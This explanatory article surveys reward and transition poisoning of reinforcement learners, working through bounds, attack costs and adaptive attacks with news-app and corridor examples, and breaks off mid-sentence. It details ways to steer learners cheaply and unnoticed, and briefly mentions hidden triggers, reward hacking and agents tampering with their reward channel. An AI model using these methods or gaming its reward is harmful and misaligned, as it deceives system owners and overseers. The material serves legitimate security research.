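# Reward poisoning and other attacks on online reinforcement learners, and training in multiple environments as a defence

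## What is an online learner, and where can an attacker interfere?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, improves by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusts what it does next. Engineers use the method to play games, control robots, rank recommendations and tune language models. The reward is the learner's only measure of success, so anyone who can alter the rewards it records can alter what it learns. Researchers call this reward poisoning, and they study how much it can change a learner's behaviour, how much effort it takes, and which defences limit the harm. One proposed defence is multi-environment training, in which a single agent trains in several environments and combines what it learns, in the hope that an attacker who interferes with some of them does little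 damage overall.

### Policies, values and regret

Suppose a news app chooses its top story and learns from clicks. The usual model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by its sets of states and actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor. In the app, the states might include "the reader has just opened the app" and "the reader has just finished an article". The actions are the kinds of story on offer, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and they depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier in the visit.

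The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a click ten steps from now counts for about a third of a click now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total of discounted rewards if the learner takes that action and then follows a given policy. Q-values can rank actions quite differently from immediate rewards. For example, a gossip headline may get a click now but make the reader less likely to come back, which reduces later rewards.

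An online learner starts without knowing how the environment works and gathers data by acting in it, whereas an offline learner learns from a fixed log. The online learner therefore has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions that look worse. A common method is $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the learner picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

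Regret is the reward that a learner loses over time compared with always following the best policy. Ignoring states turns the news example into a one-state MDP, or "multi-armed bandit". If readers click on local news 60% of the time and on gossip 40% of the time, each display of gossip adds 0.2 to the regret. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average regret per step tends to zero even though the total can keep growing. Chen and colleagues prove that a standard bandit algorithm is no-regret, with regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 lost clicks in a million displays.

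### One update, and one false click

Q-learning, a classic online method, keeps a table with one estimated Q-value for each pair of state and action, and revises one entry after every step. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, write the revision with the attacker's change $\delta$ already in it. It comes to two steps:

$$y = r + \delta + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,y - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

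Here $s$, $a$ and $r$ are the current state, action and true reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $b$ ranges over the actions available in $s'$. The target $y$ is the value estimated from the new experience, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old entry moves towards $y$.

Suppose the table gives local news 5.0 and gossip 4.8 for a reader who has just opened the app. The app shows local news, the reader clicks, and the best entry in the next state is 5.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new experience is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 5.0 = 5.5$. A learning rate of 0.5 moves the entry halfway there, to 5.25. Now let an attacker delete the click from the record, so that $\delta = -1$. The experience is worth only 4.5, the entry drops to 4.75, and gossip comes out on top. (With a learning rate of 0.1 the entry would drop only to 4.95, and the attacker would have to delete five clicks in a row.)

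One genuine click on local news would restore the correct order, but the app now shows gossip by default. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and there are only these two kinds of story, local news appears on one visit in twenty, so the correction may take a while. The error also spreads to entries whose own rewards the attacker never touched, because whenever another state leads to this one, the update for that other state uses the best entry here, which is now 4.8 instead of 5.25.

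Many theorems about poisoning assume a no-regret victim, but Q-learning is not always one. If $\varepsilon$ never shrinks, random actions can keep reducing the reward in every episode (one run of the task, such as one visit to the app). The analysis in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) allows for a loss of up to $\varepsilon$ times the episode's length in each episode. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) proved the first regret bounds for ordinary Q-learning with discounted rewards in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*. Under Boltzmann exploration, where the better an action looks, the more likely the learner is to choose it, regret grows slowly if the best action is clearly better than the runner-up, but can grow almost linearly if the two are nearly tied. A variant that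 mixes in a shrinking $\varepsilon$ avoids this problem, with regret of roughly $N^{9/10}$ after $N$ steps. This only just counts as no-regret, since at a million steps it is about 250,000, again ignoring constants.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, because a table soon becomes impossibly large. Even a screen of 100 black-and-white pixels has about $10^{30}$ states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) also gives continuous quantities and raw images as reasons for the change, and warns against assuming that convergence results for tables carry over to networks. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes value-based methods that train the network to reduce the squared gap between its Q-value and a target like $y$ in the equation above, using past steps stored in a replay buffer. Because all states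 share the network's weights, a false reward in one state can shift the values of many others, and a false reward that enters the buffer can affect several updates. Networks can also contain hidden triggers, which are input patterns that set off behaviour chosen by the attacker that otherwise does not appear.

### The choices that make up an attack

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, split a single step into four moments: the environment enters a state, the learner receives an observation of it, the environment receives the learner's action, and the learner receives a reward. An attacker between the learner and the environment can interfere at any of these points.

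| Channel | What the attacker changes | In the news app |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The score that the learner records | Bots click on gossip, or malware deletes clicks on local news |
| Transition | Which state comes next | Fake readers click on local news and then close the app |
| Action | Which action the environment receives | Malware swaps the story after the app has chosen one |
| Observation | What the learner perceives of the state | A forged history makes a new reader look like a regular |

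When an attacker changes the action, the learner credits a genuine reward to the wrong action, so a click on gossip goes into its table as a click on local news. Transitions are sometimes a more natural target. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) give two examples: stock control, where supply and demand drive the state, and chatbots, where the state is the conversation so far. They also found that the best transition attack is much harder to work out than the best reward attack, and may not exist in some environments. Most research has focused on rewards. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on poisoning the human feedback that trains language models, cites seven works on reward poisoning in ordinary reinforcement learning, two on transitions and one on actions.

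How long the damage lasts depends on when the attack happens. Zhang and colleagues distinguish attacks on a finished policy, which usually disturb what the agent perceives, from attacks during learning. The first kind leaves the policy unchanged, whereas a poisoned learner keeps its bad policy after the attack stops. A system like the news app never stops learning, so any attack on it happens during training. An attacker can also alter a stored log before an offline learner reads it. Zhang and colleagues consider this easier than attacking an online learner, because the attacker sees all the data at once and doesn't have to decide step by step.

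McMahan and colleagues express the attacker's goal as a reward function. An attacker who wants to do damage earns the negative of the victim's reward, while one with a target policy earns a point each time the victim's action matches it. Zhang and colleagues allow the target policy to leave the action unspecified in most states, since an attacker may care about only a few. An attacker can sometimes impose a target policy without lowering the victim's reward. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, give the example of two products that attract equally many clicks, where the seller of one wants the recommender to show only that product. If the seller succeeds, the recommender loses no clicks, so a defender who watches only for falling performance would miss the attack.

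The attacker's knowledge varies widely between papers, and "white-box" and "black-box" do not always mean the same thing. In Zhang and colleagues' white-box setting, the attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm and sees the current Q-table at every step. The attack can therefore be adaptive, meaning that its changes depend on what the learner has learned so far. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker knows the environment, but all it knows about the algorithm is that its regret grows more slowly than time. Ma and Zhou's attacker knows little beyond how fast the learner's regret grows.

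An attacker's budget can be defined in several ways, and an attack that stays within one kind of budget can far exceed another. Suppose the rewards are ratings between 0 and 1, and the learner sees a million of them. Lowering every rating by 0.01 meets a very tight per-step limit (the largest change allowed to any single reward), but the changes add up to 10,000. Turning 1,000 ratings from 1 to 0 changes only a thousandth of the steps and adds up to 1,000, but it breaks any per-step limit below 1. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) fixes the share of steps attacked by having the attacker supply each reward with a set probability. Some limits are meant to keep the attack from raising suspicion, and McMahan and colleagues express these as a set of permitted changes at each point. For example, a click can only be 0 or 1.

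For long attacks on online learners the usual measure is the total, or attack cost. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, add up the size of every change:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|\delta_{t,h}|$$

where $\delta_{t,h}$ is the attacker's change to the reward at step $h$ of episode $t$, $T$ the number of episodes and $H$ the number of steps in each. The cost is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average change per episode tends to zero. They call an environment attackable with respect to a target policy if, against any no-regret learner, some attack of sublinear cost makes the learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes. Zhang and colleagues use "attack cost" for something else, the expected number of rounds in which the learner's Q-table disagrees with the target, so figures from the two papers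 are not comparable.

### False rewards, changing rewards and gamed rewards

The idea of reward poisoning assumes that a true reward still matters after an attacker has falsified the recorded one. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) models this with two MDPs that differ only in their rewards. An undefended agent optimises its score in the poisoned MDP, but its owner receives the rewards of the true one. In the earlier example, readers click on local news 60% of the time and on gossip 40%. If an attacker deletes every click on local news, an app that shows gossip a million times has no regret according to its own records, but it gets about 200,000 fewer real clicks than it would have got by showing local news.

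An "adversarial MDP" is a different situation from this one, despite its name. In the version that Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026) study in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, an adversary chooses a new reward function for each episode without reacting to the learner, and these are the true rewards. For example, readers' tastes may change from day to day during an election, but a click is worth the same each day. Because the best policy may also change from day to day, regret here compares the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight.

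Ma and Zhou show that bandit algorithms are vulnerable to poisoning even when they are built to handle arbitrarily changing rewards. They distinguish an "environmental adversary", who sets the real losses, from an "attacker", who falsifies them on the way to the learner. If the attacker fixes the false losses in advance, the learner is in the same position as if those losses were real. Its regret guarantee still holds, but with respect to the false losses.

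In a "corrupted MDP", a fixed environment with a limited amount of tampering, the bound on regret depends on which environment regret is measured against. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) summarise the known bounds in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*. Measured against the original environment, regret over $K$ episodes can be held to about $\sqrt{K} + C^L + C^P$, where $C^L$ and $C^P$ are the total corruption of losses and of transitions. Measured against the corrupted environment, the bound is $\sqrt{K} + C^P$. $C^L$ drops out because the corrupted losses now count as real.

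In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a reward is false. Ma and Zhou give the example of an attacker who sells a product and hands out coupons to promote it. Customers with coupons really do click more, and the recommender records their clicks correctly, so whether the reward is false depends on what the recommender's owner meant to measure. A click from a bot is much more clearly a false reward.

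Reward hacking does not require an attacker. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, through a flaw in either the reward or the environment. If the news app learns that misleading headlines get clicks, the clicks are real and accurately recorded, but the designers chose a poor measure of what readers want. Protecting the reward channel from outsiders would not help; the designers need to revise the reward or repair the environment. Reward tampering is closer to poisoning. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term for agents that manipulate the reward channel itself. The record is then false, as it is after an attack, but the learner falsified it.

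## How can false rewards steer a learner toward a chosen policy?

A no-regret learner eventually follows the best policy for the rewards it receives. An attacker can therefore falsify the rewards so that the target policy becomes the best one, and the learner will then find it. The more slowly the learner's regret grows, the less the attacker has to falsify.

### One state and two actions

The argument is simplest in a bandit, which has only one state. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) begins with an "oracle attack", in which the attacker knows the average reward of every action. When the learner takes the target action, the attacker leaves the reward unchanged. When the learner takes any other action, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to put that action's average a small margin below the target's.

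Suppose action A pays 1.0 on average, action B pays 0.6, and the attacker wants the learner to take B. Each time the learner takes A, the attacker subtracts 0.6, so that A seems to pay 0.4. B now looks better by 0.2, and each use of A adds 0.2 to the learner's regret as measured in the poisoned problem. If the learner's guarantee limits this regret to 2,000 over a million steps, then

$$N_A \le \frac{2{,}000}{0.2} = 10{,}000, \qquad \text{attack cost} \le 10{,}000 \times 0.6 = 6{,}000,$$

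where $N_A$ is the number of times the learner takes A. It takes B on the other 990,000 steps or more, and each of those steps loses 0.4 in true reward. The owner is at least 396,000 worse off, which is 66 times what the attacker spent.

A regret of 2,000 in a million steps is twice the square root of the number of steps. If regret keeps growing with the square root, a run a hundred times longer can have ten times the regret. The total change to the rewards is then at most 60,000, and the average change per step falls from 0.006 to 0.0006. The total change therefore grows sublinearly with the number of steps.

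The size of the margin also matters. Lowering A's reward only to 0.55 makes each change smaller, but the same regret limit then allows 40,000 uses of A, so the bound on the total change to the rewards rises to 18,000. Lowering A's reward to 0.2 reduces the bound to 4,000.

The attacker could instead raise B's reward from 0.6 to 1.2, creating the same margin of 0.2. But the learner would then take B at least 990,000 times, and the attacker would have to add 0.6 each time, for a total of at least 594,000. Jun and colleagues reject this approach because, if it works, the total change to the rewards necessarily grows linearly with the number of rounds.

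Few attackers know each action's true average reward. Subtracting a fixed amount from every non-target reward works only if that amount exceeds the largest gap between a non-target action's average and the target's. If the attacker subtracts only 0.3 from A's rewards, A still appears to give 0.7 on average, so the learner keeps choosing it and the attacker has to keep altering its rewards. Jun and colleagues' attack instead estimates the averages from the rewards the attacker sees. They prove that the total change it makes to the rewards over $T$ rounds is only on the order of $\log T$ against two common algorithms: $\varepsilon$-greedy with shrinking exploration, and UCB, which picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate.

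In one simulation, the target action's average reward was 0.1 lower than the alternative's. An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner chose the target action in 6 of 10,000 rounds without an attack and in 9,994 with one. A UCB learner chose it in 156 of ten million rounds without an attack and in all but two with one. Most of the total change to the UCB learner's rewards came near the beginning, when a few large changes lowered the better action's average so far that the algorithm hardly tried it again.

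Attackers often can't make such large changes. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) criticises the usual model for letting the attacker alter the reward in any round and by any amount. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) showed that, for tasks with many steps, changing rewards alone may not guarantee a successful attack when rewards must stay within a fixed range.

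Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, study an attacker who can only add fake but valid records to a bandit's history before it goes live, and who wants to add as few as possible. If the target action's true average is well above the lowest possible reward, the attacker can use almost all the fake records to make the other actions look bad, and needs on the order of $K \log T$ records for $K$ actions. If the target already earns close to the minimum, the attacker has no room to push the others below it. The smallest successful attack on UCB then needs on the order of $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ records, about two thirds of which make the target look good.

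For a news app with two kinds of story and a million displays, their formula gives roughly 59,000 fake records, including about 40,000 fake clicks on a kind of story that almost nobody likes. So the attacker sometimes has to promote the target. This is practical here because the fake records stay in the learner's averages, whereas Jun and colleagues' attacker would have to tamper again at every step.

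Ma and Zhou prove that an attack designed to work on every learner with regret of order $T^{\alpha}$ must have an attack cost of at least order $T^{\alpha}$ against some of them. Controlling a learner with a weaker regret guarantee can therefore require a higher attack cost, though that learner would also perform worse when not under attack.

### From one state to many

When there are several states, the attacker has to take into account where each action leads. Rakhsha and colleagues score a policy $\pi$ by its long-run average reward per step, $\rho^{\pi}$, and assume that every policy keeps returning to every state, so that the starting point doesn't matter. Their attacker looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policy $\pi_\dagger$ the best by a margin $\epsilon$:

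$$\min_{R}\ \lVert R-\bar R\rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho^{\pi_\dagger}(R) \ \ge\ \rho^{\pi}(R)+\epsilon \quad \text{for every other policy } \pi .$$

Here $\bar R$ is the true reward function and $R$ is the false one. The number $p$ determines how the attacker measures the change. With $p=1$ the attacker adds up the changes over all state-action pairs, and with $p=\infty$ the attacker counts only the largest.

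The attacker's problem has a constraint for every policy, which makes it too big to solve as it stands. With two actions and 100 states, there are about $10^{30}$ policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the target's neighbours, meaning the policies that differ from it in a single state. The target has 100 neighbours in this example.

The reason is that if the target beats all its neighbours, it is the best policy overall. A policy that differs from the target in, say, five states is therefore not optimal, and in at least one of those states, switching to the target's action does not lower the average reward. Repeating such switches until only one difference is left gives a neighbour of the target that scores at least as well as the original policy. The target beats this neighbour by at least $\epsilon$, so it beats the original policy by at least $\epsilon$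 too.

The attacker can work out in advance how often each neighbour visits each state, because false rewards don't change the transitions. The constraints are then linear in the rewards, and standard software can solve the problem. A solution always exists. To bound its size, Rakhsha and colleagues calculate a penalty for each action $a$ that the target policy would not take in state $s$:

$$\chi_\epsilon(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\rho^{\pi_\dagger}+\epsilon}{\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}\right\}$$

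The neighbour $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise follows the target policy, and $\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)$ is the share of its steps that it spends in $s$. The numerator is the neighbour's average true reward minus the target's, plus the required margin. The attacker divides by the share of steps because the neighbour receives the penalty only when it is in $s$. If it spends a tenth of its steps there, a penalty of 1 lowers its average reward by 0.1.

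Subtracting $\chi_\epsilon$ from the rewards of the non-target actions is always enough, which gives the upper bound on the cost of the best attack:

$$\frac{\bar\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\chi_\epsilon\rVert_\infty\ \le\ \lVert \hat R-\bar R\rVert_p\ \le\ \lVert\chi_\epsilon\rVert_p$$

Here $\hat R$ is the best false reward function. The factor $\bar\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next states overlap for the two most different pairs of state and action. It is 1 in a bandit, where every action leads back to the same state. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.2, the penalty on A is 0.6, so the bounds for the largest single change are 0.3 and 0.6. Subtracting 0.3 from A's reward and adding 0.3 to B's achieves the lower bound, and the rewards then appear to be 0.7 and 0.9. The gap between the bounds widens when actions lead to very different next states.

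Once the false rewards are in place, the bandit argument carries over. If $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ is the learner's regret in the poisoned environment over $T$ steps, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{departures from } \pi_\dagger]\ \le\ \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]+2\lVert V^{\pi_\dagger}\rVert_\infty\Big).$$

$\mu_{\max}$ is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it deviates. To prove the bound, Rakhsha and colleagues show that each departure from the target policy lowers the expected future reward in the poisoned environment by at least $\epsilon/\mu_{\max}$. These losses add up to the regret, apart from a correction because the learner may end in a better or worse state than it started in. The term with $V^{\pi_\dagger}$, which measures how much better or worse than average each state is under the target policy, covers this correction. In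 a bandit, $\mu_{\max}$ is 1 and the correction is zero, so the bound is again regret divided by margin.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use the same division for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. In these environments, however, the division requires a positive margin that the attacker can create without changing rewards along the target policy.

The bound is only as useful as the learner's guarantee. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) quote one for UCRL, a no-regret algorithm for MDPs, in the longer version of the paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*:

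$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \le\ 34\,D\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log(T/\delta)} \quad\text{with probability } 1-\delta$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $D$ is the environment's diameter, roughly the time needed to get between the two states furthest apart. With four states, two actions and 95% confidence, the bound after a million steps is about 790,000 times the diameter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no learner can lose more than a million in that time, so the bound gives the attacker almost no assurance. After ten billion steps, the bound is about 1% of the number of steps, multiplied by the diameter. For runs of ordinary length, an attacker therefore has to rely on the learner doing much better than the bound guarantees.

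### One large penalty or many small changes

The smallest change to the reward function is not usually the cheapest attack on an online learner. A second example shows why. A learner with discount factor 0.9 starts in a state with two actions. "Stay" pays 0.5 and keeps it there. "Leave" pays 0 once and takes it to a second state, which pays 1 at every step from then on. (Suppose that someone puts the learner back at the start from time to time, so that it gets more practice. The values below ignore this.)

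Staying for ever is worth $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$, and leaving is worth $0+0.9\times 10=9$. The attacker wants the learner to stay and has to overcome a gap of 4. There are at least three ways to do it:

| Attack | Condition for "stay" to win | Change needed | When the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise "leave" once | $9-c<5$ | $c>4$ | Each time the learner leaves |
| Lower "leave" and all later rewards | $9-10d<5$ | $d>0.4$ | At every step from leaving until the restart |
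| Do the same and also raise "stay" | $9-10d<5+10d$ | $d>0.2$ | At every step |

The factor of 10 is the discounted sum of an endless series of equal changes. Spreading out the attack reduces the largest change from over 4 to just over 0.2, which could matter a great deal if the learner's owner checks for unusual rewards. But the third attack's total change to the rewards grows linearly with the length of the run. The attacker must add at least 0.2 to the reward for every "stay", even when the learner is doing exactly what the attacker wants, and this adds up to over 200,000 in a million steps. With a single penalty of 4.5 for each departure, even 10,000 departures would add up to only 45,000, and the number of departures grows more slowly than the length of the run.

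An attacker whose per-step limit lies between 0.2 and 0.4 can make "stay" the best policy only at linear cost. With a limit below 0.2, the attacker can't make it the best policy at all. The longer paper's general lower bound gives the same threshold. When two actions lead to entirely different states, as here, the largest change must be at least $(1-\gamma)/2$ times the gap, or $0.05\times 4=0.2$.

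Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, had already studied the problem for an offline learner, which estimates an MDP from a log and then solves it. They prove that false rewards can produce any target policy, provided there is no limit on their size. The attacker writes down a table of Q-values in which the target's actions come out on top, and works backwards to the rewards that would generate it:

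$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{b}Q(s',b)\big]$$

Suppose the attacker in the example wants "stay" to be worth 5 and "leave" 4.5, with the second state still worth 10. The formula gives "stay" its true reward, $5-4.5=0.5$, and "leave" a reward of $4.5-9=-4.5$, the same as in the single-penalty attack.

Ma and colleagues also show that the largest change needed is between $(1-\gamma)/2$ and $(1+\gamma)/2$ times a gap in Q-values. However, they calculate the gap using Q-values for the optimal policy in the clean data. An optimal learner that stays once would leave at the next step, so "stay" has a Q-value of 8.6 and the gap is only 0.4. The bounds are therefore 0.02 and 0.38, and the true threshold of 0.2 lies between them.

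In a test on a small maze, the attack raised rewards along the attacker's chosen route and lowered them along the original one. The total change was 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the rewards themselves, both measured as the square root of the sum of squares. The log contained each state-action pair only once, so the attacker could raise each reward along the chosen route with a single change. An online learner would collect the reward on every trip, so the attacker would have to raise it each time.

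Rakhsha and colleagues therefore require that an online attacker leave the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged. The best false rewards are then $\hat R=\bar R-\chi_\epsilon$. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner departs from the target, so the expected total change is at most the largest penalty times the bound on departures. For a no-regret learner, this bound grows sublinearly.

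### Poisoning transitions

An attacker who changes the transitions leaves every reward genuine but makes the unwanted actions lead to worse states. In the example, the attacker could make "leave" usually fail and return the learner to the start. If leaving succeeds with probability $q$, it is worth $0.9\,[10q+5(1-q)]=4.5+4.5q$ to a learner that otherwise stays. This is less than 5, the value of staying, only if $q$ is below 1/9, so the attacker has to block more than eight attempts in nine.

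Suppose instead that "leave" gives an immediate reward of 0.6 rather than 0. Even if every attempt to leave fails, leaving is worth $0.6+4.5=5.1$, and redirection cannot make "stay" better. Redirection can reduce an action's value only to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the worst state in the environment. It therefore cannot steer the learner away from an action with a high enough immediate reward, or from any action in an environment whose states are all about equally good. A bandit has only one state, so the attacker cannot redirect the learner at all. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that the attack may also be impossible when all rewards are equal or nearly so, since every policy then collects about the same reward.

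Their attack is guaranteed to succeed if the target action's immediate reward plus its expected future value exceeds the unwanted action's immediate reward plus the value of the worst state by a large enough amount. The required gap grows with the margin and with how long the target policy takes to get around the environment. The attacker must also keep at least a small fraction of each original transition probability, so that no state becomes unreachable.

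The best transition attack is also harder to find. How often a policy visits each state depends on the transitions, so the constraints multiply unknown visit frequencies by unknown probabilities. This makes the problem non-convex, and standard methods can get stuck on suboptimal solutions. If the attacker may not change the target policy's own transitions, the problem splits into a small convex problem for each pair of state and non-target action. An online attacker needs this restriction anyway to keep the attack cost sublinear, so it only has to solve the easier problem.

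In the longer paper, Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker change both rewards and transitions. Moving probability from a good state to the worst one lowers an action's value in proportion to the difference between the two states' values. The attacker therefore does best to redirect the learner away from the best states first, then use false rewards for any further reduction needed. In their simulations, which penalise a unit of reward change three times as heavily as a unit of transition change, redirection is more efficient when the two states' values differ by more than about 0.67.

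### What happened in simulation

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks on a chain of four states. Two give a reward of 0.5, one gives −0.5, and the reward of the fourth varies between experiments. The learner can go left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the learner lands in a random state. The target policy is always to go right.

They first gave the poisoned environment to an agent that simply calculates the best policy. Reward attacks worked at every margin they tried, from 0 to 1, but needed larger changes as the margin grew. Attacks on transitions alone became impossible above a margin of 0.85 when the agent maximised its average reward, and above about 0.75 in the longer paper, with a discount factor of 0.99. Attacking both rewards and transitions could require much smaller changes than attacking either alone. When the attacker left the target policy's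 own actions untouched, the largest single change was much bigger, as in the stay-or-leave example.

The average times needed to calculate an attack, from the longer paper, reflect the difference in difficulty:

| Attack | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions only | 3.09 s | 126.97 s |
| Both | 8.35 s | 273.20 s |
| Both, leaving the target's actions untouched | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |

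The times in the second and third rows are for approximate solutions because the researchers had to search by trial and error. A hundred states is tiny by the standards of deep reinforcement learning, and Rakhsha and colleagues list large and continuous environments as future work.

They then attacked online learners, using a reward of −2.5 in the fourth state and a margin of 0.1, and averaged the results over 20 runs. When the attacks on UCRL left the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged, both the share of steps on which the learner departed from that policy and the average attack cost per step kept falling, as the theory predicts. Attacks that could also change those rewards steered the learner too, but their total cost rose in proportion to time. The same pattern appeared in a navigation task with nine states.

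The longer paper adds an attack on Q-learning with a constant exploration rate of 0.001. The frequency of departures from the target policy and the average attack cost both fell at first and then levelled off. Because the exploration rate never shrinks, the learner still departs from the target about once in 2,000 steps, and each departure adds to the attack cost. The total cost therefore grows linearly with the number of steps, but it is still low, with around 500 departures in a million steps.

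## How much must the attacker know about the learner and its environment?

An attacker who fixes the false rewards before training starts has to know the environment but needs to know very little about the learner. If the attacker can also watch the learner's Q-values change, the attack can work much faster. An attacker who begins with no knowledge of the environment or the learner can still succeed in principle by inferring the missing information from the learner's experience.

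### What small changes cannot do

Zhang and colleagues study an attacker that knows the environment, sees the Q-table, and can change the reward by at most $\Delta$ at each step. The victim is an $\varepsilon$-greedy Q-learner in a corridor of four cells, with a goal beyond the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, entering the goal gives 1, and the learner starts beside the goal. The attacker wants the learner to walk right everywhere except in the leftmost cell, where it should keep walking left into the wall.

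With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking right from the leftmost cell is worth 0.3851. Bumping into the wall once and then walking right is worth 0.2466, so the attacker has to close a gap of 0.1385. As in the stay-or-leave example, which had the same discount factor, changes of at most $\Delta$ per step can narrow the gap by no more than $20\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is below 0.0069, the learner therefore ends up walking right, whatever the attacker does.

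To prove this for attackers who adapt to the learner, Zhang and colleagues compare the learner with two imaginary learners that go through the same states and actions. At every step, one receives $\Delta$ more than the true reward and the other receives $\Delta$ less. The real learner's Q-values always lie between those of the imaginary learners, which settle at $10\Delta$ above and below the true values. The proof requires that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

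The paper has four thresholds in all:

| Threshold | How to find it | In the corridor | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$ | $(1-\gamma)/2$ times the best action's smallest lead over the runner-up in any state | 0.0069 | Below it, the learner ends up with the truly optimal policy |
| $\Delta_2$ | $(1-\gamma)/2$ times the best action's largest lead over the target action | 0.0069 | Below it, the attacker cannot make the target policy last, but may keep the learner from the optimal one |
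| $\Delta_3$ | $(1+\gamma)/2$ times the largest lead of a non-target action over the target action | 0.132 | Above it, an attack with fixed false rewards works |
| $\Delta_4$ | By simulation | 1 | Above it, the fast adaptive attack works |

Ma and colleagues found the same two fractions for offline learners, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues later recovered $\Delta_3$ as a special case of their own test for attackability. Whenever the target policy is not already optimal, $\Delta_3$ is $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times $\Delta_2$. That is a factor of 19 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 199 with $\gamma = 0.99$, which leaves a wide range where neither guarantee applies. In simulation, attacks on the corridor still worked at $\Delta = 0.1$, a little below $\Delta_3$. (The simulations used a constant learning rate of 0.9, which the theorems behind the first three thresholds do not cover.)

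Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers choose rewards that leave a large gap between the best action and the others. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gaps tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same.

### Why watching the learner saves time

An attack with fixed false rewards has to wait for the learner to explore. In the corridor, a learner with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that already walks right everywhere steps left with probability 0.05. It takes about 8,000 steps on average to first reach the leftmost cell, and about 153,000 if the corridor is one cell longer. Until then, no false reward can teach it what to do there. The time that $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration takes to try every action in every state can grow exponentially with the number of states, and so can Zhang and colleagues' bound on how long the fixed attack takes.

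An attacker who can read the Q-table can reorder the actions at once by changing each reward just enough. In the earlier news-app update, with a learning rate of 0.5, an honest click raised local news to 5.25 while gossip stood at 4.8. Only half of any change to the reward reaches the table, so the attacker has to take a little over $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$ off the reward to put gossip on top. With a learning rate of 0.1, the honest entry would be 5.05 and the attacker would have to take off more than 2.5. Fast attacks therefore need a high limit on the change allowed at each step, especially when the learning rate is low.

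Pushing for the target policy straight away would fail in the corridor. The target policy itself sends the learner right in every cell but the leftmost, so the learner would hardly ever see the leftmost cell. The fast adaptive attack instead deals with one target state at a time:

1. The attacker ranks the target states by their distance from the start, farthest first.
2. Using false rewards, the attacker leads the learner to the first state on the list by the shortest route.
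3. Once the learner is there, the attacker changes its rewards until the target action has the highest Q-value.
4. The attacker moves on to the next state on the list, without disturbing the target actions already in place.

The order matters because if the attacker first taught the learner to walk right from the second cell from the left, the learner could reach the leftmost cell only through a random move.

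Let $J$ be the expected number of steps off target, which is Zhang and colleagues' measure of cost. If the per-step limit never gets in the way, then

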